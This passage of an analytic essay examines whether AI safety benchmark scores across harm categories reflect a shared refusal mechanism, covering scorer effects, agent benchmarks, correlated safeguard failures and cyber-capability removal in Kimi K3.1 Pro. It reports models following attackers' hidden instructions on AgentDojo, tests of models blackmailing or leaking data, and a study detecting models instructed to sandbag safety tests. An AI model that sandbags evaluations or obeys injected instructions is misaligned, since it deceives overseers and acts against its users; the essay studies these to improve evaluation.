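| B | Careful | 80 + 10 − 5 = 85 | 80 + 10 − 5 = 85 |
| C | Careless | 80 − 10 + 5 = 75 | 80 − 10 − 5 = 65 |
| D | Careless | 80 − 10 − 5 = 65 | 80 − 10 + 5 = 75 |

Developer effort contributes 10² = 100 to the variance of each score, and the safeguard's own part contributes 5² = 25. The correlation between fraud and hate is therefore

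100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8.

The correlation matrix of the models' fraud and hate scores has eigenvalues of 1.8 and 0.2, so one factor accounts for 90% of the variation. Yet disabling the fraud safeguard in any of these models would not change its response to hate. The correlation comes from differences between developers, and it falls to zero when we subtract each developer's average from its models' scores.

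Developers seem to differ in this way. In Zhang and colleagues' data, xAI's Grok models, which make up 16 of the 61 configurations, gave unsafe answers at rates between 5.3% and 28.1%. The rates for the other four developers' configurations were between 2.3% and 11.8%. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) finds that safety behaviour is stable across generations and sizes within a model family, and attributes the differences between families mainly to training done after the initial training on text.

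*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models on a wider range of 37 behaviours, including honesty, resistance to manipulation and acceptance of human correction. Scores for most of them also rose and fell together across models, with self-preservation as the main exception. Anthropic's three models ranked first, second and fourth overall, and Mistral's three took the last three places. A difference in how thoroughly developers trained their models is a much more plausible explanation than a single mechanism for all these behaviours.

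General ability could also contribute to a common factor. Petrova and Burden cite the finding in *Safetywashing* (2024) that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with a score for general capabilities. A more capable model might recognise both disguised fraud and coded hate speech because it understands text better, even if it refuses them through different mechanisms.

The general factor need not represent the same thing in every language model. *Heterogeneous item populations across individuals* (2021) proves that a one-factor model can fit a group's answers to a psychological test even if each person's answers depend on a different, unrelated factor, provided that each person relies on a single factor throughout. Similarly, one language model could score well because it recognises harm accurately, and another because it refuses anything that sounds alarming.

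A shared mechanism can also exist without a general factor. Suppose the same refusal mechanism works equally well in every model, but models differ in how often they fail to recognise fraud and, independently, in how often they fail to recognise hate. Fraud and hate scores would then be uncorrelated across models, even though damage to the refusal mechanism in any one model would lower both.

Rivera and colleagues' data could support a better test, since the full set of 192 models includes 36 from Alibaba, 19 from Mistral and 17 from OpenAI. Researchers could score the models by harm topic and compute correlations among each developer's models. If the general factor disappeared, differences between developers would be its likely cause. If it remained, a shared mechanism would be more plausible, though the factor might also appear because a developer improved all its safeguards from one generation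 to the next.

Comparing variants of one model would also rule out differences between developers as the cause of a general factor. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) used prompting and further training to make 73 to 89 variants of each of three models, and found the same three factors in every set. The study measured behavioural traits instead of categories of harm, but researchers could apply its method to variants trained on fraud alone, hate alone and so on. A general factor in those variants' safety scores would mean that training on one kind of harm had changed how the model responded to the others.

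## Whether the same category name measures the same thing in different benchmarks

Two benchmarks can both report a privacy score but use different questions or count different answers as safe. Analyses that compare fraud scores with hate scores assume that each score measures what its category name describes. Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested whether their five policy-based benchmarks rank the same models as safest in each category.

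### A test from psychology

Their method comes from a psychology paper, *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959), which argued that every test score mixes the trait of interest with effects of the method used to measure it. One of its examples was a 1934 study that measured schoolchildren's courtesy and honesty through classmates' ratings and a word-association test. Classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with the word-association measure of courtesy. The ratings seem to have captured a general impression of each child more than courtesy or honesty in particular.

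Campbell and Fiske thought that measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate more highly (convergent correlation) than measures of different traits (discriminant correlation), even when the different traits are measured by the same method. They also noted that most measures of differences between people probably fail this requirement.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell treated harm categories as the traits and benchmarks as the methods. Their test requires, for example, that fraud scores from two benchmarks rank models more similarly than scores for fraud and another category from the same benchmark do.

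### Ten categories in five benchmarks

The five benchmarks were HarmEval, HEx-PHI, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and ForbiddenQuestions. Each has a set of prompts and a scorer, which consists of a judge model, its instructions and a threshold for calling an answer unsafe. The 13 open models were four standard chat models, three variants modified to stop refusing, and six fine-tuned versions, some for finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers graded the same answers, so differences between scorers can't come from random variation in the answers.

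The table shows average rank correlations across the 13 models.

| Category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 | +0.029 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 | +0.006 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 | +0.006 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 | +0.003 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 | −0.026 |
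| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 | −0.027 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 | −0.029 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 | −0.332 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 | −0.395 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 | −0.387 |

Four categories pass and six fail, but fraud and malware differ less than this count suggests. With 13 models, a correlation of 0.84 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.95, so margins below 0.03 in either direction could easily be due to chance. For the first seven categories, the safest conclusion is that the two kinds of correlation are about equal. The gaps for hate, privacy and political campaigning are more than ten times as large and much less likely to be due to chance.

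Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this analysis exploratory because they matched categories by name, and prompts under the same name may not test the same thing. CatQA's political campaigning category, for example, had a misleading name. They also suggest extending the analysis to more benchmarks, human graders and other risks, such as biosecurity.

The researchers also read the prompts on which scorers disagreed most. Some asked how surveillance cameras or data breaches could reveal private information. For these, some scorers penalised any substantive explanation, while others penalised only answers with details that someone could act on. Scorers also disagreed when a model refused a prompt about race or politics but still explained the issue. A scorer that checks for any ethical concern might flag such an answer, while one that checks for usable help would not. Benchmarks are more likely to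 agree about fraud, where it is easier to tell whether an answer would help someone commit it.

### A shared response or a shared scorer

The correlations of 0.66 to 0.84 between different categories in the same benchmark have two possible explanations. Each model may handle all harms similarly, so a model that is weak on fraud is also weak on malware. Or the scores may correlate because the same judge grades every category by the same rule, much as the classmates' general impressions linked their ratings of courtesy and honesty.

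A simple model shows how much each explanation could contribute. Suppose that the variation in a score has a general part G, a part C specific to the category, a part M specific to the benchmark, and random error. If these parts are independent and equally large in every category and benchmark, the expected correlations are

same category, different benchmarks: G + C;

different categories, same benchmark: G + M;

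different categories, different benchmarks: G.

Passing the test means only that C is larger than M. A model that treated all harms alike would have a large G and a small C, so its categories would barely pass or would fail, even if the benchmarks measured harm well. The third correlation would show G directly, but Khan and Hadfield-Menell report only the first two.

The first two still set limits on G, because the parts cannot add up to more than 1. For fraud,

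G ≥ 0.842 + 0.813 − 1 = 0.655.

At least 65% of the variation in fraud scores would then be common to all categories and benchmarks, and at most 19% would be specific to fraud. The minimum for G is between 0.58 and 0.69 in all six categories with correlations near 0.8, so a shared scorer can't be the main reason that scores in these categories rise and fall together. For privacy, however, G could be anything from 0 to 0.29, and M would be at least 0.395, so the scores depend more on the benchmark than on anything the benchmarks have in common.

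These limits are rough, since the table suggests that the parts differ in size between categories. The choice of models also inflates G. Two of the three variants modified to stop refusing ranked among the four least safe models in every comparison, and Gemma always ranked among the three safest. If those two variants always came last, Gemma always came first and the other ten models were in random order, two rankings would still have an average correlation of about 0.54. The correlations for hate, privacy and political campaigning are lower, so in these categories the benchmarks probably rank even some of the safest or least safe models differently.

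The modified variants provide some evidence of a shared response, because a change aimed at refusal in general made them less safe overall. But they provide little evidence about whether ordinary models that differ on fraud also differ on malware. Repeating the analysis without the modified variants would help answer that question.

### What changing the scorer does

How unsafe a model appears depends heavily on the scorer. ForbiddenQuestions' own scorer rated 97% of the answers to its prompts unsafe. The figure for the same answers was about 45% with StrongREJECT's scorer, 35% with HarmEval's, 29% with HEx-PHI's and 12% with JailbreakBench's. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left the ForbiddenQuestions scorer out of their model rankings because it barely distinguished between models.

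Across the whole experiment, a model's unsafe rate varied more when the researchers changed only the scorer (median standard deviation 0.155) than when they changed only the prompts (0.099). The scorer mattered more for eight of the 13 models, but the researchers call this comparison suggestive because the sample is small.

This result supports the shared-scorer explanation less than it may seem to. A scorer that is equally strict with every model raises all their unsafe rates without changing their order, so it creates no correlation between categories. The explanation requires scorers to favour different models, and the evidence that they do is mixed. Six models barely changed rank between comparisons. Seven models nearer the middle of the ranking moved more, and one fine-tuned for finance ranged over nine places.

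Changing only the judge's instructions seems to matter less. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) used 12 versions of the instructions to grade the same HarmBench answers from six models. The rankings had an average Kendall's tau of 0.89, where 1 means identical order. The safest model and the least safe model almost never changed rank, and most reversals involved the other four. The wording affected some harm categories much more than others, so a particular wording could make a model look weak in just one category. Besides their wording, Khan and Hadfield-Menell's scorers differ in their judge models and their definitions of an unsafe answer.

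Researchers could test this more directly with their data by correlating models' scores on fraud answers graded by one scorer with their scores on malware answers graded by another. If the correlation stayed near 0.8, the models' behaviour would be the likely cause, whereas a sharp fall would suggest that the original correlation came from using the same scorer for both.

### Broad labels across 48 benchmarks

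Safety benchmarks with the same label agree with each other less than capability benchmarks with the same label do. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 benchmarks that separated models reliably. They labeled each benchmark by what its developers said it measured. The average correlation between benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 higher for capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, than for safety concepts, such as refusal, bias and privacy. The gap was 0.21 among models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among later ones, so older models do not explain the gap.

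These labels are much broader than fraud or hate. "Unsafe behaviour" covers both a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge and a test of sycophancy (a tendency to agree with the user), and there is little reason to expect one model to do well on both. Desai and colleagues caution that weak correlations may mean a concept has several parts, not that the benchmarks are bad.

Their results on bias come closer to Campbell and Fiske's test. Some benchmarks measure both gender and race bias, so the effect of the group can be compared with the effect of the benchmark. On average, the correlation between scores for different groups on the same benchmark was 0.72 higher than the correlation between scores for the same group on different benchmarks. A model's gender-bias score thus predicts its race-bias score on the same benchmark much better than it predicts its gender-bias score on another.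 This gap is even larger than the one for privacy in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study.

An item in BBQ, a test of social bias, suggests how such a result can arise. In it, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model must answer who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because of a stereotype or careless reasoning. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. They also reviewed model releases and found that BBQ accuracy was the only bias measure in their sample reported for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

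The form of the test also mattered. When Desai and colleagues estimated the effects of test form and shared label together, two benchmarks' use of a language model as judge predicted how similarly they ranked models, but a shared label did not. When they also separated multiple-choice tests from tests that look for an exact written answer, both effects helped predict the similarity, though test form still had the larger effect. For example, SG-Bench tests refusal in several formats, and its multiple-choice version grouped with other multiple-choice tests instead of with refusal tests that let the model write freely.

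Bias in one judge model is unlikely to explain this, because the advantage of format over label stayed the same when the researchers rescored four benchmarks with a different judge. The formats may instead test different abilities. Picking the safe option from a list tests whether a model recognizes harm, while a free response tests whether it refuses, so scores in the two formats could disagree even if both were accurate.

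### Harm done by agents

Agents can cause harm with or without a harmful request from the user. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm gives an agent harmful tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent hide an attacker's instructions in material the agent reads. ODCV-Bench puts an agent under pressure to meet a target by breaking legal, ethical or safety rules. In the table, higher scores mean a model is less safe.

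| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

For the 11 models with complete results, the four rankings showed no sign of agreement. Kendall's W was 0.10 (p = 0.94), which corresponds to an average correlation of −0.2 between rankings. Four unrelated rankings would have an average W of 0.25.

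Li and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks measure independent aspects of safety, but the InjecAgent results weaken that conclusion. Ten of the 11 models scored zero on InjecAgent and Grok failed one case in 50, so the benchmark barely distinguishes between the models.

The AgentDojo scores are also surprising, because GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apparently followed every hidden instruction there but none on InjecAgent. Li and colleagues attribute this to highly capable agents following all instructions, including an attacker's. A reversed scale would produce the same pattern, and the conclusion depends heavily on ruling that out. W is about 0.19 when recalculated from the published scores, with tied models sharing a rank. Reversing the AgentDojo scale would raise W to about 0.56, which would be unlikely if the rankings were unrelated.

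Small samples can also produce misleading patterns in either direction. *Safety, or Just Capability?* compared models' scores on AgentHarm and R-Judge, which asks models to spot unsafe behaviour in records of agents' actions. The correlation was −0.64 across the first seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but 0.02 across 18 models.

The same study provides the best evidence on whether agent harms fit the pattern for harmful requests. It compared agent benchmarks with a chat test that used StrongREJECT's harmful requests and three jailbreaks, and adjusted for models' general knowledge. Across 19 models, safety on AgentHarm had a correlation of 0.72 with safety on the chat test. Correlations with the chat test were 0.21 for InjecAgent and −0.11 for R-Judge's measure of how well models recognise harmless records. AgentHarm's correlation with a test of whether models blackmail people or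 leak information in fictional scenarios was only 0.13.

Carrying out harmful tasks for a user therefore seems to fit the pattern, while other unsafe behaviour by agents may not. This makes sense if the shared part is mainly a tendency to refuse harmful requests. An agent that reads a hidden instruction in an email has to notice that the instruction didn't come from its user, and the instruction may look harmless. An agent under pressure to meet a target may not have received a harmful request.

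The correlation of 0.72 is uncertain, since resampling developers gave a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests used OpenAI models as graders, although using other graders changed the result little. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so an incompetent agent can score as well as one that refuses. The study used AgentHarm's overall score, so it doesn't show whether a model that is weak on fraud in conversation is also weak on fraud when it acts as an agent.

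## Whether category-by-category testing misreads a model with a shared response to harm

A system card that lists good scores in twelve harm categories could mislead readers if they treat each score as separate evidence that the model can be trusted, while the model handles the categories partly through shared parts. The scores would then be less separate than they look. That could mean that most of the scores add little to a comparison between models, or that one fault could lower all of one model's scores at once, and either claim can be true without the other.

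### Testing the premises

How people read these scores matters because the scores inform decisions about models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell note that developers cite them in system cards, independent auditors use them to advise on deployment, and Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models using standardised protocols. They argue that such rules often don't specify what counts as valid evidence for a particular claim, so developers can choose the prompts, scorers and thresholds.

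Treating overlapping scores as separate most clearly affects averages. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Rivera and colleagues point out that an unweighted average gives extra weight to any behaviour that several similar benchmarks measure. A model can also raise such an average by refusing more requests of every kind, including harmless ones.

One objection is that a table of category scores doesn't imply that the categories are independent. Someone who looks for the lowest score to find where a model is weak isn't misreading the table. The first premise applies only to readers who treat many good scores as much stronger proof of safety than a few. Neither paper measured how readers interpret the scores, so neither shows how common that mistake is.

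The second premise has better support. The pruning results are the most direct evidence that different harms depend on the same weights, but those weights help a model write harmful answers, so damaging them makes the model safer. The refusal experiments are more relevant to faults that make a model less safe, because ablating a single direction disabled most of Gemma's refusals across several kinds of harm.

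The misreading argument holds if a shared direction or set of weights is a necessary part of the mechanism. It doesn't have to be the whole mechanism, and Orgad and colleagues say the weights they pruned are only part of it. If refusals of fraud and hate both depend on the same step, a fault in that step affects both, however much else differs between them.

A more serious objection is that the evidence for a shared response comes mainly from requests for help with harmful tasks. The second premise is therefore plausible for fraud, malware and physical harm in conversation, but doubtful for a list that also includes the ways agents go wrong.

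Testing by category can still be informative when a model has a shared refusal step. Suppose a model refuses 95% of fraud requests and 80% of hate requests. The shared step cannot explain this gap by itself. The model may recognise hate less reliably, the hate prompts may be harder, or the scorer may be stricter on them. If recognition differs, the two scores contain separate information about it, even though one fault in the refusal step could lower both.

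### How much twelve scores add to a ranking

Suppose that an evaluator ranks models by their average over n categories. The scores vary equally across models, and every pair of categories has the same correlation r. One category's score then accounts for this share of the variation in the average:

(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

For twelve categories with a correlation of 0.8, the share is 9.8 / 12 = 0.82. If the average came from m unrelated scores, one of them would account for only 1/m of its variation. Setting 1/m equal to the expression above gives the equivalent number of unrelated scores:

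m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r) = 12 / 9.8 = 1.2.

When used to rank models, twelve such scores therefore provide about as much information as 1.2 unrelated ones. Adding more categories barely helps, because the equivalent number of unrelated scores can never exceed 1/r, which is 1.25 here.

| Correlation between categories | Equivalent number for 12 categories | Equivalent number for 314 categories |
|---|---|---|
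| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.22 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 0 | 12 | 314 |

The correlation of 0.8 is close to what Khan and Hadfield-Menell found between concrete harms, such as fraud and malware, within the same benchmark. That figure is probably too high for ordinary models, because their sample included variants modified to stop refusing. The correlation of 0.22 is the median between agent-safety benchmarks in *Safety, or Just Capability?*.

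Scores from different benchmarks may be even less related. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite a 2026 study by Gringras that found almost no agreement across benchmarks. Most of the variation came from particular models doing well or badly on particular benchmarks. But such differences can come from the scoring as well as the models, so a low correlation doesn't guarantee that each score adds useful information about safety.

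A result of 1.2 also doesn't mean that a model has roughly one level of safety in every category. At a correlation of 0.8, the gap between two scores has a standard deviation of

√(2 × (1 − 0.8)) = 0.63

times that of a single score. If models' refusal rates have a standard deviation of ten percentage points in each category, the gap between fraud and hate has one of about six points. Some of that is measurement error, but the rest could matter a great deal to a company that worries mainly about fraud.

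### One fault in every category

A common failure is one fault that lowers a model's safety in many harm categories at once. Suppose that a model has twelve safeguards, one per category, and that each fails in 1% of new situations, such as an unfamiliar style of conversation. If the failures are independent, all twelve occur together with probability

0.01¹² = 10⁻²⁴,

or once in a trillion trillion situations. If one shared safeguard covers every category, all twelve fail together once in 100.

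The third hypothesis, a shared core with category-specific parts, falls between these extremes. In the middle column below, a tenth of each category's failures come from a common fault.

| Outcome | Separate safeguards | A tenth of failures shared | One shared safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A given category fails | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Average number of failed categories | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| At least one category fails | 11.4% | 10.4% | 1% |
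| All twelve fail | 1 in 10²⁴ | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

In the last row, the middle column is much closer to the right-hand column, even though nine-tenths of its failures are separate. Even a small shared part accounts for almost every total failure, so the argument doesn't require a model to treat all harms as one thing.

The same effect appears with only two safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the probability that both fail on the same input as p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)), where p₁ and p₂ are their failure rates and ρ is the correlation between their failures. If each safeguard fails on 1% of inputs, a correlation of 0.1 makes a double failure about 11 times as likely as it would be if the failures were independent.

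On average, a shared safeguard leads to as many category failures as separate safeguards would, but they are concentrated in fewer situations. One repair can improve every category. However, an attacker needs to find only one weakness to get help with every kind of harm, and the developer has no separate safeguards to rely on while repairing it.

A failure common to all twelve categories would lower every score, so category-by-category testing would catch it if it appeared under test conditions. But if the failure appears only in long conversations and the test uses single requests, all twelve scores stay high. Adding a thirteenth category tested in the same way would be very unlikely to reveal the problem, while a few long conversations about any of the existing twelve might.

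Neither calculation's result follows from the other, because the correlation of 0.8 describes differences between models, while the failure rates describe the situations one model meets. If the correlation comes only from differences between developers, the twelve scores are nearly redundant for ranking models, but the chance of a given model failing in all twelve categories could still be one in 10²⁴. If each model instead uses one refusal mechanism for all categories, and these mechanisms are equally good, the scores might rank models on twelve unrelated abilities, even though a single fault could disable a model's refusals in every category.

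### What a shared response leaves to each category

A shared response to harm affects whether a model will help with harmful requests, but how much damage its help could do depends on its knowledge and skill, which vary by category. A model that complies with a request for malware but writes code that doesn't run is less dangerous than one that can break into a network.

For this reason, some developers set separate risk thresholds. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the two cyber outcomes that Beam's developer considers most serious. One is an attack on critical infrastructure that causes casualties, economic catastrophe or major disruption. The other is a broad shift in the balance between attackers and defenders. Beam would receive the highest rating, "Critical", only if it contributed decisively to either outcome in a way that existing open models or poorly protected frontier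 models could not. Neither a refusal score nor a result about hate speech can show whether a model meets that threshold.

Harm categories also differ in their stakes, but Li and colleagues reviewed 40 benchmarks of agents' behaviour and note that scoring by severity is rare. Even if one general score predicted every category's refusal rate, an evaluator would want to be much more certain about the categories in which a single failure is intolerable.

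Governments also ask about particular harms. In October 2026, China proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find software vulnerabilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). An official applying such a rule needs to know what a system can do with malware, regardless of how the model represents harm internally.

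Another reason to keep categories is that a test of the general response alone could miss a fault in the category-specific residuals that Park and colleagues isolated. Some residuals, such as those for fraud and malware, are weak, but this doesn't justify dropping those categories, because the weakness may only reflect the mix of categories in the taxonomy.

The most important reason to test categories separately is that some harmful requests, such as those for expert advice or copyrighted text, don't trigger a model's shared response to harm. Good results on fraud and weapons are weak evidence of how the model will handle these requests. The more a model relies on the shared response, the more its evaluators need to test harms that depend on a legal rule or on facts outside the conversation.

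### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3.1 Pro, a recent model, shows that a developer can change what a model can do in one category. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released it in October 2026, with open weights to follow by November 4. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training (training after the initial training on text), including reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains.

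Moonshot noticed that the model became better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities as this training grew. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced the increase to security material in its general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both when training the version it released, but kept general coding tasks. On an internal test of exploiting recently disclosed vulnerabilities, the released version succeeded on 81.0% of tasks within three attempts, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the security material and tasks.

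The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks. Since the comparison version lacked only the risk-reduction measures, the increase is good evidence that they worked. But the released model still did better than Kimi K3. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, also found that the released model matched Anthropic's model on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks.

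The removal acts on ability, whereas refusal governs willingness. As a rough approximation,

chance of useful help = chance of complying × chance of succeeding.

If the model complied with 1% of hacking requests like those in the test, the removal would lower the chance of useful help from 0.905% to 0.81%. If refusal failed completely, the removal would lower the chance from 90.5% to 81%. The relative reduction is about a tenth in both cases. Unlike another layer of refusal training, the removal keeps its effect when refusal fails, so it offers some protection against a common failure, though only a small amount here.

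The distinction matters because some models barely refuse hacking requests. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the earlier Kimi K3 together with the UK institute. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. Since the model did not refuse, it was limited by its hacking ability, which only a test specific to hacking could measure.

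Kimi is weaker evidence that hacking forms a cleanly separate category inside a model. According to Maier, its hacking ability came from broad training not aimed at hacking, and the model kept most of that ability after the removal. General coding skill probably supports much of what remains. Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% on the company's own test of long coding tasks, up from 55.95% for Kimi K3, but the two models also differ in how much training they received, so the comparison doesn't show how much the removal hurt performance. Testing K3.1 Pro before and after the removal on ordinary coding, and on refusal of fraud and hate, would show how far the effect spread.

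Beam's developer uses the same approach as Moonshot. It removed material such as malware source code from Beam's training data and added refusal training specific to cyber misuse. Beam therefore has two kinds of protection in this one category, and the data removal doesn't depend on the model refusing.

### Testing the shared response and the categories together

An evaluator with a fixed budget need not choose between testing categories and testing the shared response. Suppose that the budget allows 600 prompts. Category coverage might use 50 prompts for each of twelve categories, all of them ordinary single requests. A crossed design could instead test the same twelve categories under five conditions, with ten prompts for each combination:

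12 × 5 × 10 = 600.

Each category still gets 50 prompts, and each condition gets 120. If a model answers 90% of independent prompts safely, the standard error is about four percentage points for a category and three for a condition. The design can therefore detect a large weakness in a category or a condition. It is worse at detecting a weakness confined to one category under one condition, because ten prompts give a standard error of over nine points.

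This invented example shows how to read the results. It gives the percentage of safe answers for three categories under three conditions, and assumes enough prompts to make the figures reliable.

| Category | Single requests | Long conversations | Agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 98 | 70 | 97 |
| Malware | 97 | 68 | 71 |
| Hate | 96 | 69 | 96 |

All three scores fall by about 28 points in long conversations, which is what a common failure would produce. Only the malware score falls in agent tasks, which suggests a fault specific to that category. Ordinary category coverage provides only the first column, where neither problem appears. Damage to the model's general abilities or a scorer that handles long answers badly could also lower a whole column, so each condition needs harmless requests and a check on the scorer as well.

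Researchers have already used parts of this design. Zhang and colleagues tested 18 kinds of harm in ten languages, and Guan and colleagues tested three domains both directly and with a jailbreak. Orgad and colleagues used eight kinds of jailbreak to check whether the effect of pruning survived stronger attacks. They were studying a mechanism, but an evaluator could use the same idea to test whether a model's safety fails in all categories together.

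The next step is to measure what each category adds. For twelve scores with a correlation of 0.8, the best linear prediction of one score from the other eleven accounts for

(11 × 0.8²) / (1 + 10 × 0.8) = 0.78

of its variation. The remaining 22% is either specific to that category or random error. At a correlation of 0.22, the other scores would account for only 17%. Evaluators could separate specific information from error by repeating the test with new prompts. If a model scores worse on malware than its other results predict, and does so again with different malware prompts, the weakness is probably real.

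Rivera and colleagues recommend a similar check before adding a benchmark to a suite. Stewart and colleagues tested whether separate abilities for seven topics improved predictions. A short adaptive test could estimate a model's general tendency to refuse, which would leave more of the budget for categories with high stakes or unpredictable results.

Overlapping scores can, however, help detect sandbagging, in which a model changes its behaviour because it recognises a test. Rivera and colleagues tested this by instructing models to be as cautious as possible, in some runs only on their weakest harm category. They then used a statistical check to compare each model's pattern of safe and unsafe answers with the pattern expected from its overall ability. With the threshold set to flag 10% of normal models, the check flagged 90% of the runs in which models were told to be cautious only on their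 weakest category.

The check works because prompts that measure a common ability make some patterns of answers much more likely than others. If every answer depended on a separate ability, no pattern would look suspicious. The check caught only 35% of runs in which the model was cautious about everything, because such a model resembles a safer one. Comparing the model's ability with its earlier results caught 84% of those runs. All these models were following instructions to sandbag, and a model that had learned to hide its sandbagging might be harder to catch. Even so, cutting a benchmark down to the few prompts needed for a ranking could discard answers that help expose a manipulated result.

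A developer could test how far the shared response extends by holding one category of harm out of safety training and then testing the model on it. Researchers have done this with small classifiers, and Guan and colleagues trained chat models on one domain of harm and tested them on others. Outside evaluators cannot choose a developer's training data, but they can keep some test categories unpublished. The held-out harms should include cases such as copyright as well as obvious dangers, though no held-out category can fully represent a harm nobody has thought of yet.

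Finally, a report can show how the scores relate to each other. *DANGERLENS* (2026), which studies dangerous representations that safety training may hide, gives one overall average and eight estimates for particular hazards, so readers can see whether the average hides differences between hazards. A system card could add the correlations between categories across models, which would help readers judge how much a score adds to a ranking. It could also add the correlations across test conditions within one model, which would show whether categories fail together.

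Those correlations mean little without details of the scoring. Khan and Hadfield-Menell recommend publishing the judge model and its version, the scoring instructions, the threshold for an unsafe answer and how results are combined. They also suggest checking judges against current models' answers, since a judge that once worked well may no longer distinguish between models. They advise using at least two benchmarks before making a claim about illegal activity, malware or financial advice.

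### Evidence from larger models

Nearly all the evidence about shared parts inside models comes from open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues' experiments on refusal included models with up to 72 billion parameters, but pooled the harm categories, so they did not compare one harm with another. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost 90 times as many as the largest model in the main pruning experiments, though it uses only some of them for each token.

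A larger model has more capacity to represent fraud and hate separately, but it may also form a better general concept of harm and apply it more widely. In the pruning results, transfer between categories was weaker in the largest model, but differences in how the models broke down could explain that, so the results don't show which effect is stronger.

Studies of behaviour cover larger models. Rivera and colleagues studied 192 models, ranging from one billion to about a trillion parameters and including closed models from the leading developers. Vaugrante and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning had broad effects in OpenAI's GPT-4.1. These results make it less likely that shared responses occur only in small models, but they do not show which parts of a large model the categories share. Outside researchers with enough computing power could repeat the pruning and refusal experiments,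 category by category, on Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model close to the frontier.
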